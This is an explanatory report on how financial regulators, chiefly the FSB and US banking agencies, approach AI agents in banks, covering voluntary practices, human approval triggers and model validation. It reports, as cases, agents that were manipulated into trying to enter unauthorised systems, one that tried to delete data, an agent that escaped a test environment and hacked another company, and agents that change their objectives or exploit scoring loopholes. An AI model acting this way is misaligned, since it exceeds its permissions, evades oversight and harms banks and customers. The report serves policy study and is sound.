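# How financial regulators are approaching the risks of AI agents in banking

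## AI agents in banks and the authorities that oversee them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out a multi-step task, using other software, with little human involvement. Banks use agents to look for fraud and to help traders with research, and some are exploring them for parts of trading itself. The authorities that oversee banks already have rules on computer models, cyber security and outside suppliers, and they are now working out how far those rules cover agents. The main international text on the subject is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and of the international committees that set financial standards. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

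### What an agent may do

Banks used AI long before they had agents. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to default from facts such as income, debts and past repayments. A chatbot takes a question and returns text. In both cases, programmers have fixed in advance what happens before and after the model runs. An agent instead receives a goal and plans steps to reach it. It calls another program to carry out a step, such as searching a customer database, and uses the result to choose what to do next, until it reaches the goal or stops.

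Everyday labels are a poor guide to this difference. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board described credit models that approve or decline card applications, and chatbots that handle payments and loan requests. Such a credit model makes an important decision, but it is not an agent because it follows the same steps for every applicant. A chatbot comes close to being an agent once the bank connects it to the payment system and lets it work out which steps a request needs.

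It is more useful to ask what the bank permits the system to do. When a customer disputes a card payment, for example, an agent that may only read data can gather the relevant transactions and summarise them for an employee. An agent that may also propose actions can draft a refund, which has no effect until the employee accepts it. An agent that may carry out actions pays the refund itself. If the agent confuses two shops with similar names, an employee who sees the summary or draft has a chance to notice the mistake, but an agent that can pay will have sent the money before anyone checks.

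Even with read-only access, an agent may expose customer details, either because an attacker has manipulated it or because it fails to identify the details as sensitive. The FSB listed both possibilities in June. Limits on what an agent may do also need technical controls to enforce them. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a summary of the final version, describes a large life insurance company that tested its agents and found that they could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one tried to delete data files.

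Long tasks add a further difficulty. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, as the FSB observed in the draft, and can go wrong at any of them. In a hypothetical case where an agent performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. Nearly one task in five would then contain a mistake. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might correct others, but a low error rate per step does not guarantee a low error rate per task.

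### A fraud-detection agent at work

The June draft describes an agent in daily use at a large international bank, which the Financial Stability Board does not name. The bank already had AI systems that monitored more than 80 million signals a day: transactions, card and online payments, and customers' activity in its digital channels. Its data scientists and engineers built the agent on top of these systems in three months. The agent looks for new kinds of fraud and scam and proposes detection rules, which are instructions for intercepting payments that fit a certain description.

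The agent runs continuously. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses its severity, analyses the context and drafts a rule. The rule takes effect only after the bank's fraud analysts review and approve it.

An example with invented figures shows what the analysts contribute. Suppose that in one evening 60 customers fall for the same scam, and each sends between £450 and £500 to an account less than a week old. The agent detects the pattern and proposes holding every payment in that range to an account that new. According to the day's records, the rule would have stopped 54 of the 60 fraudulent payments but also 900 genuine ones, so only about one held payment in 18 would have been a fraud. An analyst might narrow the rule to customers who have never paid the recipient before. If the narrower rule catches 48 frauds and holds 150 genuine payments, about one held payment in four is a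 fraud. Compared with the agent's rule, it lets six more frauds through but spares 750 customers a blocked payment. The approval step leaves people to decide policy questions such as how many genuine customers the bank is willing to block to prevent one fraud.

The FSB reported that the agent contributed to writing or updating three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. This compares one bank with itself a year earlier, and fraudsters' methods and the bank's other defences may also have changed in that time, so the agent's own share of the fall is uncertain.

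This agent reads and proposes, and people decide whether its proposals take effect. Its record is therefore decent evidence that an agent can do valuable work under close supervision, but little evidence of how the same agent would perform if it could change the bank's rules by itself. Not every agent can work this way. A team can review a stream of proposed rules, but the FSB considered it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. In the final version, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, which would let the agent take some actions without asking.

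### How widely banks use agents

Most official figures cover AI of every kind, not just agents. In a February 2026 speech, ECB Banking Supervision, the part of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks, said that more than 85% of those banks used AI in some form. That figure would include a bank with one old fraud model and no agents. In November 2025, ECB Banking Supervision published supervisory reports from 107 large banks for 2023 and 110 for 2024, which show AI use rising overall and in credit scoring and fraud detection.

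British figures come from a survey run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms reported using AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products are built on, made up 17% of the uses firms listed. The 2026 edition explicitly covers agents. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Whittaker (2026) notes that firms could respond until 31 July and that participation was voluntary, which may skew the results towards firms with more AI to report.

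The figures on agents specifically come from outside government. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a worldwide survey of firms and authorities. According to Private Banker International, it found that more than 80% of financial firms use AI to some extent and that 52% are experimenting with agents. These figures cover financial firms of all kinds, and an experiment may involve only a few employees. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counts every use of AI that 50 banks announce. Agents made up 31% of the uses announced in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% the quarter before. These counts are better evidence of what banks want to publicize than of what they use, since a bank may announce a project early or keep a working one quiet.

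The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives reason to distrust all such percentages. It cites two official surveys with very different results. One found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025, while the Bank of England and the FCA found that around 75% of the firms they surveyed had. The two surveys covered different populations of firms. Across the economy, large firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so a survey that includes many small firms will produce a much lower figure.

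Definitions are a worse problem for agents than for AI in general. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to be sceptical of banks' claims of adoption, because the industry has no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on its spending. The FSB's draft is also somewhat loose. Its glossary describes agentic AI as working with limited human oversight, while another passage describes agents that carry out complex goals independently. The fraud-detection agent fits the glossary definition reasonably well, but a count that required independent action would exclude it.

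So almost all large banks seem to use AI, and trials of agents seem to be common. None of these figures shows how many banks let an agent move money or change a customer's account without approval, which is what a supervisor would most want to know. The FSB's descriptions suggest that few did by mid-2026. The FSB found that banks were more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions than in operations and risk management, and it saw little evidence of generative AI, which produces text and other content, trading entirely by itself.

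The authorities also have catching up to do. Private Banker International reports that 48% of the 130 authorities surveyed by the Cambridge researchers were still exploring AI for their own work or had not engaged with it at all. An October 2025 FSB study found that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI's risks to the financial system and were short of good data, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

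### Who oversees the banks

Several bodies share responsibility for banks' use of AI, but only some of them can give a bank an order. The G7 Cyber Expert Group is made up of officials from the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G7, seven large advanced economies. It advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors on cyber threats to the financial system. The FSB has a wider remit that covers banking, insurance and markets, and it tries to coordinate the work of national authorities and standard-setting bodies. Under its charter, its decisions are not binding.

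The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the standard-setting body for banks. Its members, central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, negotiate common standards, most famously on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. These standards do not bind banks until a country, or the European Union, writes them into its own rules.

Supervisors enforce the rules. They examine individual banks and can order them to change. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the work. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, monitors banks' financial soundness alongside the Financial Conduct Authority. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks directly and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities such as Germany's BaFin.

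Many of the same institutions belong to several of these groups. The Bank of England is a member of the Basel Committee, the FSB and the G7 group, and it also supervises banks at home. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) sets out the Bank's plans for 2026, which include paying more attention to AI in its dealings with firms and continuing to coordinate with foreign regulators and international bodies. Officials who help draft an international text may well have its ideas in mind when they next question a bank.

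### From statement to binding rule

These bodies publish many documents, and the titles don't reliably show what a bank must do. The table ranks the main kinds of document by legal force, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of document | Example | Effect on a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | G7 Cyber Expert Group on AI and cyber security, September 2025 | No duty; signals what worries the authorities |
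| Voluntary practices | The FSB's 12 sound practices for AI | No duty; a bank may adapt them or leave them |
| International standard | Basel Committee capital standards | No duty until a country adopts them |
| Supervisory guidance | SR 26-2, the US agencies' April 2026 guidance on models, which excludes agents | No direct legal duty; describes what supervisors regard as good practice |
| Supervisory requirement | The European Central Bank's demand for cyber security plans | The banks concerned must comply |
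| Binding rule | DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Every firm in scope must comply, and authorities can penalise breaches |

The European demand shows that a supervisor can act quickly without new legislation. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the central bank told the large banks it supervises to submit a comprehensive cybersecurity action plan within months. The law firm expected BaFin and other national authorities to make similar demands of the banks they supervise.

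Documents near the top of the table can still matter. The law firm Skadden writes in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the June draft created no new international standard but is likely to influence supervisors, and it advises financial institutions to compare their own arrangements with the draft. The industry evidently worries that voluntary text could become binding. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, asked the FSB in July to ensure that the practices and case studies did not become prescriptive requirements. The concern has some substance, since an approval step that suits one bank's fraud team could be a bad fit for a small lender with different systems. The final version remained voluntary, and DIGIT reports that institutions can adapt the practices to their size, complexity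 and exposure to AI risks.

### The vulnerabilities behind the rules

A badly run agent is primarily a problem for its own bank and that bank's customers, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is concerned with failures that spread. In a 2024 report, it identified four vulnerabilities through which AI could threaten the financial system: dependence on a few suppliers; market correlations; cyber risk; and model risk, together with data quality and governance. The FSB repeated the list in its June 2026 draft and added risks particular to agents, such as unauthorised actions and disruption of the systems they connect to. Different branches of bank regulation deal with each of these risks.

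Model risk is the danger that a bank acts on a wrong model or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Banks manage it by testing models before and during use, and by holding named people accountable for the results. Agents make both more difficult. A tester can run a credit model on thousands of past applications and compare its estimates with what happened. An agent is harder to test this way because it may take different steps each time, and some of its errors may appear only once it is working in live systems.

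Banks face cyber risk both from criminals who use AI to attack them and from attacks on their own AI. An agent with access to many systems is an attractive target. If an attacker takes control of it, or it malfunctions, the damage can reach everything it connects to. This is a risk to operational resilience as well as security, because the bank has to keep its critical services running through the disruption or restore them in time.

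Few banks could build a foundation model, so most rent models and computing power from suppliers. The FSB described the markets for cloud services, hardware and foundation models as often highly concentrated. A supplier may change the model behind a bank's agent without adequate notice, which may change how the agent behaves. A supervisor can hold the bank responsible for its choice of supplier, but the supervisor's powers over the supplier are a separate legal question because the supplier is not a bank.

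Market correlation is the hardest of the four for any one bank to detect. Banks that rely on the same models and data may respond to bad news in the same way at the same time, all selling the same assets and driving prices down further. Each bank's agent could pass every test its own bank sets, because the danger comes from the agents' combined actions. An authority can therefore detect it only by gathering information from many banks at once.

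## What the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee have asked of banks

The Financial Stability Board's broadest response to these vulnerabilities is a set of 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. They affect a bank's conduct only if a supervisor uses them to assess the bank or the bank's directors decide to follow them.

### How voluntary guidance reaches a bank

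Officials from national authorities do the drafting. A Financial Stability Board (FSB) group on AI, led by Ho Hern Shin, worked on the practices under a committee chaired by Michelle Bowman, who also has a leading role in overseeing American banks as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In its June draft, the FSB said it had built on its own earlier work and that of national authorities, and had taken information from financial institutions and their technology vendors. It illustrated some of the practices with case studies of what unnamed institutions already do.

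The FSB then took comments for six weeks, until 22 July, and asked seven questions, including whether the practices struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 respondents, including JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Friendship State Bank, the advocacy groups Better Markets and Finance Watch, more than a dozen individuals and many technology and consulting firms. Some of those firms presumably hope to sell banks the controls that the FSB recommends, so the number of replies is a poor measure of how much banks care.

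The final version then went to the G20, whose US presidency had asked for work on AI. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that FSB chair Andrew Bailey introduced this version in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting on 15 October. The FSB expects the safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its agenda next year.

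After that, the FSB does not control how national authorities and banks use the text. An authority may simply announce the final report, as the Bank of Japan does in a notice on its website, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*. It can go further by writing a practice into its own guidance or having examiners ask banks how their arrangements compare. A bank's board can also act before any supervisor does. In June, the FSB strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to the practices when making decisions about strategy, technology and risk.

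### The 12 practices

The first four practices cover how an institution governs AI as a whole, and the other eight cover the life cycle of an individual AI system. The names below follow DIGIT's summary of the final version.

| No. | Practice | What a bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic direction and oversight | Fit its use of AI to its strategy and to the risk it is willing to take |
| 2 | Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for what |
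| 3 | AI risk management | Add AI to its existing risk processes and record where it uses AI |
| 4 | Organisational adaptability | Revise its controls and skills as AI changes |
| 5 | Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
| 6 | Technology selection | Choose a model or system that suits the task and its risks |
| 7 | Data governance | Keep the data behind its AI accurate, complete and secure |
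| 8 | Explainability and transparency | Understand how a system produces its results, or add controls where it cannot |
| 9 | Performance management | Test systems and keep monitoring them |
| 10 | Human oversight | Match human supervision to a system's risk and autonomy |
| 11 | Cyber and ICT security | Protect itself against AI-specific cyber threats |
| 12 | Third-party risk management | Manage its dependence on outside AI suppliers |

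In the draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described boards and senior managers setting limits on the use of AI, which might include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business, and revisiting earlier decisions, including decisions not to use AI for a particular task. Below the board, a bank can divide responsibility into three lines of defence. The business unit that wants an agent assesses its benefits and risks, a separate risk function makes its own assessment, and auditors independently check that the arrangement works. The FSB considered it essential to keep testers and auditors separate from the team that builds the system.

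Agents make the record-keeping in practice 3 harder. The FSB found that some large international banks keep a central inventory of their AI in dedicated software. Each entry may show a system's purpose, its risk rating, the people responsible for it and its approvals. For agents, banks have added the tools each one can use and the limits on its behaviour. Some banks reuse one agent in several processes. A list organised by process can hide this shared dependence, so these banks have begun to keep records on the agent itself. A few of the more advanced ones certify the agent by reviewing it, approving it for use within defined boundaries and entering those boundaries in the inventory.

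The draft divided the life of a system into seven stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, re-evaluation, and retirement. The FSB offered these stages as an illustration, and a bank may divide the work differently. A bank's assessment at inception has the widest consequences because it helps determine how strictly the bank applies most of the other practices.

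That assessment combines two judgements. The materiality of an AI use is its importance to the bank's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet its main legal obligations. The risk of that use is its potential to harm the bank or its customers. An agent can easily score low on materiality and high on risk. Suppose a bank uses an agent to file letters from mortgage customers. If the agent stopped for a day, staff could file the letters by hand, so its materiality is low. But the agent can open the full records of 300,000 customers to match letters to accounts, so a malfunction or attack could expose all of those records. If the bank looked only at materiality, it would give this agent light checks.

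Under the FSB's approach, a bank assesses risk before and after controls. If the invented bank restricts the agent to names and account numbers, the risk before controls stays the same, but the remaining risk drops sharply. The bank would repeat the assessment at intervals, after an incident and whenever it gives the agent more important work. Reassessing when the work becomes more important matters because, as the FSB noted, institutions often try AI in minor operations first and extend it to critical ones as they grow comfortable with it.

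### A flexible text with limited aims

Proportionality is the principle that a bank's effort should match its size and the stakes. The Financial Stability Board's draft applied it to institutions and to individual uses of AI. A large bank with many links to other institutions may need more robust practices than a small lender, and either can treat an internal search tool more lightly than an agent that handles payments. A smaller institution may apply only the practices relevant to it, or modify them. For example, the FSB reported without criticism that some banks that use little AI keep their inventory of it in a spreadsheet. The final version keeps the principle, according to DIGIT's summary.

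This approach is weak because each bank largely judges for itself what is at stake. The FSB explained materiality in general terms in June but set no thresholds, and GFMA, the industry association, asked it to confirm that firms are best placed to develop their own methods. Leaving this to firms is sensible in one respect, because a threshold that suits a global bank would be useless to a credit union. But a bank that underrates an agent's materiality at the start can apply light controls for as long as it uses the agent and still say that it has followed the practices.

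The FSB said in June that the practices were "not intended to establish an international standard", to prescribe one approach or to influence a firm's choice of technology. It also said in the draft that an institution that adopts them must still meet all its local legal obligations.

According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the June draft to deal with the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models available, although it thought some of the practices would help. Yet those models were a large part of why the subject seemed urgent. *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, by the law firm Linklaters, begins with growing concern about advanced AI and cyber security, prompted in part by the AI company Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system. The 12 practices give banks only part of a plan for defending against attackers with such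 a model.

### What respondents asked for

GFMA broadly supported the draft and wanted it to stay flexible. Besides asking that practices and case studies not become requirements, it was mainly concerned about duplication. Banks already have processes for model risk, cyber security and suppliers, and GFMA wanted the FSB to confirm that banks could use these for AI where they work, without building a second set of committees and forms. It also wanted the FSB to present AI inventories, detailed documentation and particular cyber security frameworks as examples.

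GFMA asked the FSB to avoid any language that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk internal tools, automated checks and alerts may work as well as a manual review that adds nothing. It also argued that oversight should be judged by whether it works in practice, since having a review step proves little. GFMA's position is partly self-interested, because reviewers cost money, but it is right that a required review can be ineffective. An employee who approved hundreds of proposals a day without reading them would satisfy a rule requiring human review but catch no mistakes.

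Some of GFMA's requests would have made the text more demanding. It wanted more on oversight after deployment, because prior approval is not enough when an agent's effective capabilities may change later. Banks would have to monitor the agent's behaviour continuously and be able to reconstruct the steps it took. GFMA also proposed a tighter definition of agentic AI, based on a system's ability to pursue goals, use outside tools and take actions with real-world effects. A definition like that would help surveys count agents consistently, making their results easier to compare.

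GFMA was least willing to have banks take responsibility for their suppliers. Most large language models that banks use come from a few companies that do not share their training data or testing methods, so GFMA asked the FSB to accept other checks where a bank cannot inspect the data. It also asked authorities to treat dependence on a few AI providers as a problem for the financial system, since an individual bank may have little bargaining power.

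AI Standards Lab, a respondent from outside the banking industry, reached a similar conclusion. It suggested that supervisors or sector-wide bodies might be the right ones to monitor whether different institutions' models behave alike. The 12 practices cannot provide for this because they are addressed to individual institutions.

### How the text on agents changed

The final version of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) recommendations is stricter about agents than the June draft. The draft listed many steps that some institutions take to oversee generative AI and agents, including defining which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. In October, the FSB turned that example into a recommendation that firms set approval triggers, and it called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reported.

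The FSB's other change was to remove the last item on the June list, which called for adapting human resources controls to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". In the final version, the FSB instead warns firms that an agent's reasoning differs from a person's, and that it may pursue the goals it is given in ways nobody expected.

The original idea of treating an agent as a member of staff had some merit. An employee has an identity in the bank's systems, access to only some of them, and a manager who answers for the work, and an agent should have the equivalent. But many of the limits employees observe are never written down. In a hypothetical case, a manager asks for a backlog of 300 disputed payments to be cleared by Friday. An employee would know not to simply refund all 300 customers, but an agent might do so because it would clear the backlog. A bank that thinks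 of the agent as an employee may not notice that it has left out the most important instruction.

The FSB lost little by dropping the phrase, since the draft separately covered the useful parts of the comparison, such as giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs for a task. The FSB had already raised part of the warning about goals in its June account of the risks, which noted that agents can change their own objectives and exploit loopholes in the way they are scored. The final version added that concern to the advice on what firms should do.

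According to The Express Tribune, the FSB attributed the tougher text to feedback, institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. In July, between the two versions, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This was one of several incidents that worried policymakers.

GFMA got some of what it wanted. The practices stayed voluntary, and the FSB removed the "synthetic employees" line, which GFMA had objected to. But GFMA was one of more than 120 respondents, so these changes can't be credited to it alone. On human oversight, the FSB reached a reasonable compromise by asking for more in higher-risk uses, which is compatible with GFMA's request for a lighter approach to low-risk ones. DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and suppliers. GFMA had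 asked for more on what suppliers should disclose, but on documentation it had mostly wanted reassurance that banks could do less.

### The Basel Committee's position

The Basel Committee has no standard specific to AI agents. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board listed international guidance written specifically for AI. The list included its own work and two documents from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards for securities markets, but nothing from the Basel Committee. IOSCO published a toolkit on AI for supervisors in May 2026, as GFMA noted in its response, so securities regulators have gone further in this respect than banking regulators.

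The Basel Committee's contribution is more general. The FSB drew on the Committee's 2021 publications for the concepts of critical operations and the three lines of defence, and cited a 2024 publication on the benefits of AI. The Committee's 2026 report on ICT risk management is more relevant to agents, because an agent works through a bank's other systems. But ICT risk covers every kind of technology failure or attack, and the report does not set a standard for agents.

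There is a reasonable argument for leaving things this way. International bodies generally prefer rules that apply to any technology, and a bank's duty to keep payments running is the same whether an agent, a flood or a faulty software update causes an outage. GFMA warned that rigid rules for specific technologies would quickly become obsolete, which is plausible given how fast agents are changing. But a general duty to keep services running does not help a bank decide when an agent should stop and ask for approval, and the FSB acknowledged in June that some of the risks of agents are new.

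Without a Basel standard, each authority has to decide for itself whether to adopt any of the FSB's practices. Countries are used to turning Basel standards into binding rules for banks, but the FSB's practices have no comparable path into law.

### Do voluntary practices change what banks do?

Banks can come under pressure to adopt a practice even if it never becomes a legal requirement. In a hypothetical case, an examiner visits a bank with 40 agents and finds that nobody can list which of them are able to send payments. The bank has broken no FSB rule, because none exists. But supervisors generally expect a bank to manage its operational risks, and the examiner can cite the FSB's case study of central inventories as evidence that other banks keep such records. The bank then has to explain why it does not.

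The draft's wording makes this easier because the FSB wrote most of the practices as statements of what financial institutions do, such as define clear roles, test and keep records. A supervisor can read these statements as describing normal behaviour and see a bank that behaves differently as an exception.

The law firm Skadden writes that the practices bring together expectations already emerging among major regulators, and suggests that institutions consider keeping a centralised AI inventory and strengthening their management of suppliers. GFMA wanted the FSB to present an inventory, among other things, as optional, but banks that follow such legal advice will build one even if the FSB does so.

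There are several reasons to expect that banks will remain free to choose among the 12 practices. Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for them, argued in a July speech for a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI and said that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. If she takes that view at home, American examiners are unlikely to treat the practices as a checklist. The FSB cannot examine a bank itself, and any bank can cite proportionality to justify doing less. Even policies that countries have formally agreed can stall, and the other reports that the FSB sent to the G20 in October include a review of how far its way of designing policies helps countries to implement them, according to Basar.

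Evidence of the effects will be slow to arrive and hard to interpret. The final version is less than two months old, and many of its examples came from large banks that had adopted these methods before the FSB wrote them down. Finding an AI inventory at a global bank in 2027 would therefore not be evidence of the FSB's influence. Better evidence would be banks that now rely on a spreadsheet adopting these methods, or a supervisor citing the practices when it orders a bank to change.

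The practices will probably affect large international banks more than small domestic lenders. Large international banks answer to several supervisors, so they have reason to adopt a common text that all of those supervisors helped to shape or at least recognise, and the practices may well become a benchmark for them. A small domestic lender has one or two supervisors and little reason to read an FSB report, so it will probably notice the practices only if its own authority repeats them.

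## Testing and validating models, and why US guidance leaves agents out

Banks use model risk management to list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, and they were doing so long before the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote its 12 practices. The process works well for a credit-scoring model but poorly for an agent, and in April 2026 the US banking agencies left agents out of their guidance on it, SR 26-2.

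### How a bank checks a credit-scoring model

A hypothetical bank has lent $2 billion through 200,000 personal loans and uses a model to estimate each new applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. It first adds the model to its inventory. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes inventories as common industry practice. A good inventory helps a bank understand its models both individually and together. For instance, if three models use the same credit bureau's data, one fault in that data could distort all three.

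The bank then rates the model's risk. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio. The rating also reflects the model's inherent risk, which increases with its complexity, its assumptions and any weakness in its data. The bank gives a high rating to a model that governs $2 billion of lending and checks it thoroughly. It might only list a model that picks which customers receive a leaflet, and monitor whether anyone starts using it for something more important.

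Next, validators check the theory behind the model, or what the agencies call its conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose each input. Missed payments are obviously connected to default. If the model also gave weight to the day of the week people applied, the validators would want to know why, and might find that the pattern only reflected an old Tuesday promotion. Where the theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with another model.

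Validators also compare the model's estimates with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 past borrowers a 4% chance of default. About 400 of them should have defaulted, and if borrowers default independently of one another, luck alone will rarely move the total by more than 40. A total of 520 would mean the model had underestimated the risk, or the economy had worsened in a way the model did not capture. Validators run this test on loans that the developers did not use to build the model, because a model can match the data it learned from and still fail on new applicants.

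All this is of little use unless someone can object to the results. The agencies call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know enough to find a fault, are independent enough to report it and have the standing to get it fixed. An analyst who discovers the 520 defaults may lack both independence and standing if they report to a head of lending whose bonus depends on loan volume. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes SR 26-2 as more flexible about organisational independence than the guidance it replaced.

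If the model passes validation, a manager or committee approves it for stated uses. Validation generally comes before first use, although the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model sooner, under tighter limits. Staff then watch for changes in customers, products or the economy that could make the model less accurate. They may correct its results by hand, recalibrate it or rebuild it. When the bank retires the model, it has to check that no other system still relies on its scores.

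The process works because the model produces one number per applicant, the bank can later check roughly how accurate that number was, and the model in use is the one the validators tested.

### The same steps with an agent

Now suppose the same bank wants an agent to settle disputed card payments. The agent reads the customer's complaint, searches past transactions, writes to the shop if necessary, and can refund up to $200 without human approval.

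Even the inventory entry is harder to write, because the agent combines a supplier's foundation model with the bank's instructions and a set of tools. A change to any of these can change what the agent does. If the bank switched to a search tool that covered only the past 90 days, the agent might start to reject valid complaints about older payments, even though the model had not changed. A validator who tested only the foundation model would therefore miss part of the system the bank planned to use.

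The risk rating needs a different basis too, because an agent's risk depends more on its permissions than on the size of a portfolio. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three US banking agencies, made this point in a November framework for its examiners. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). Such a simple agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2, whose definition covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates and excludes software that merely follows fixed rules.

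Validators also have less theory to check, because they cannot trace a foundation model's judgement of a dispute to a few inputs, as they can with many credit scores, and the supplier may not disclose how it trained the model. They can still examine the bank's own choices, such as whether the agent needs the power to pay refunds.

Testing against outcomes is affected most, because an agent has no fixed set of outputs. Choosing among ten actions at each of eight steps allows 100 million possible sequences, before counting the different messages the agent might write, so testers can try only a tiny sample. Someone also has to judge each result, since two different sequences may both be acceptable and an agent may issue a correct refund based on faulty reasoning.

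Old cases are of limited help in testing the agent. The bank can give it 5,000 past disputes, but the records contain only the replies that shops sent to questions from employees. If the agent asks a different question, there is no recorded answer. To supply one, the bank would have to simulate its systems, customers and shops, and any inaccuracy in the simulation would make the test less reliable.

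Once in use, the agent changes the conditions it works in. If it refunds every claim under $50 without evidence, some customers will notice and false claims will rise, so a policy that cost little in testing becomes expensive. Credit models have a milder form of this problem, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Supplier updates also make validation harder. To be 95% confident that fewer than one dispute in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment, the bank needs about 3,000 test cases in a row without a mistake. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of such a run. If the supplier changes the foundation model the next week, the bank will have tested an agent it no longer has. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that such changes make full validation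 before use nearly impossible. That may be too strong for a bank whose supplier agrees to keep a version fixed for several months, but the bank would still have to repeat much of the validation at each change.

Independent challenge is easier to apply to agents, since an expert can question an agent's permissions as readily as a model's assumptions. Approval can also work if it covers a particular combination of model version, instructions and tools, and lapses when any of them changes. Monitoring has to make up for much of what testing cannot do. It can reveal some of the agent's errors sooner than the credit model's, because a wrong refusal may bring a complaint within days, while a bad loan can take a year to show. But customers who receive money by mistake seldom complain, so a bank that relied on complaints would miss the agent's most expensive errors. To retire the agent, the bank must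 withdraw its access to other systems and find the disputes it has left unfinished.

### How errors add up over a long task

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task that needs all n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step task at 99% per step succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20), and so does a 200-step task at 99.9% per step. For small error rates, the success rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − p), which is 0.2 in both cases.

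In this calculation, any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes. If it corrects a fraction r of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p) × (1 − r). The table shows the chance of completing a task for agents with hypothetical error rates.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step, no recovery | 99% per step, four errors in five corrected | 99.9% per step, no recovery |
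|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 82% |

Correcting four errors in five lets the agent take on tasks five times as long with the same chance of success. This holds only for steps the agent can undo. An agent that searches for the wrong shop can search again, but it may be unable to recall a refund that has left the bank. A check just before a payment is therefore much more useful than one just after it, whether a program or a person carries it out.

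Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that nine disputes in ten are simple and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the tenth involves a joint account and the agent gets only 90.9% right. The average across all steps is still 99%. Over 20 steps, the agent completes about 90% of disputes without an error, compared with 82% if errors were independent, because the mistakes are concentrated in the same tasks. But it completes only about 15% of joint-account disputes without an error. A validator who looked only at the average would approve an agent that makes mistakes in most joint-account disputes.

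Correlated errors also make it harder for an agent to recover from a mistake. An agent that misreads a complaint at the start will probably check its later steps against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. The danger grows when several agents work in sequence. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a flawed decision can pass through a whole process. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider how their models interact and depend on one another, but it doesn't cover agents.

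### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

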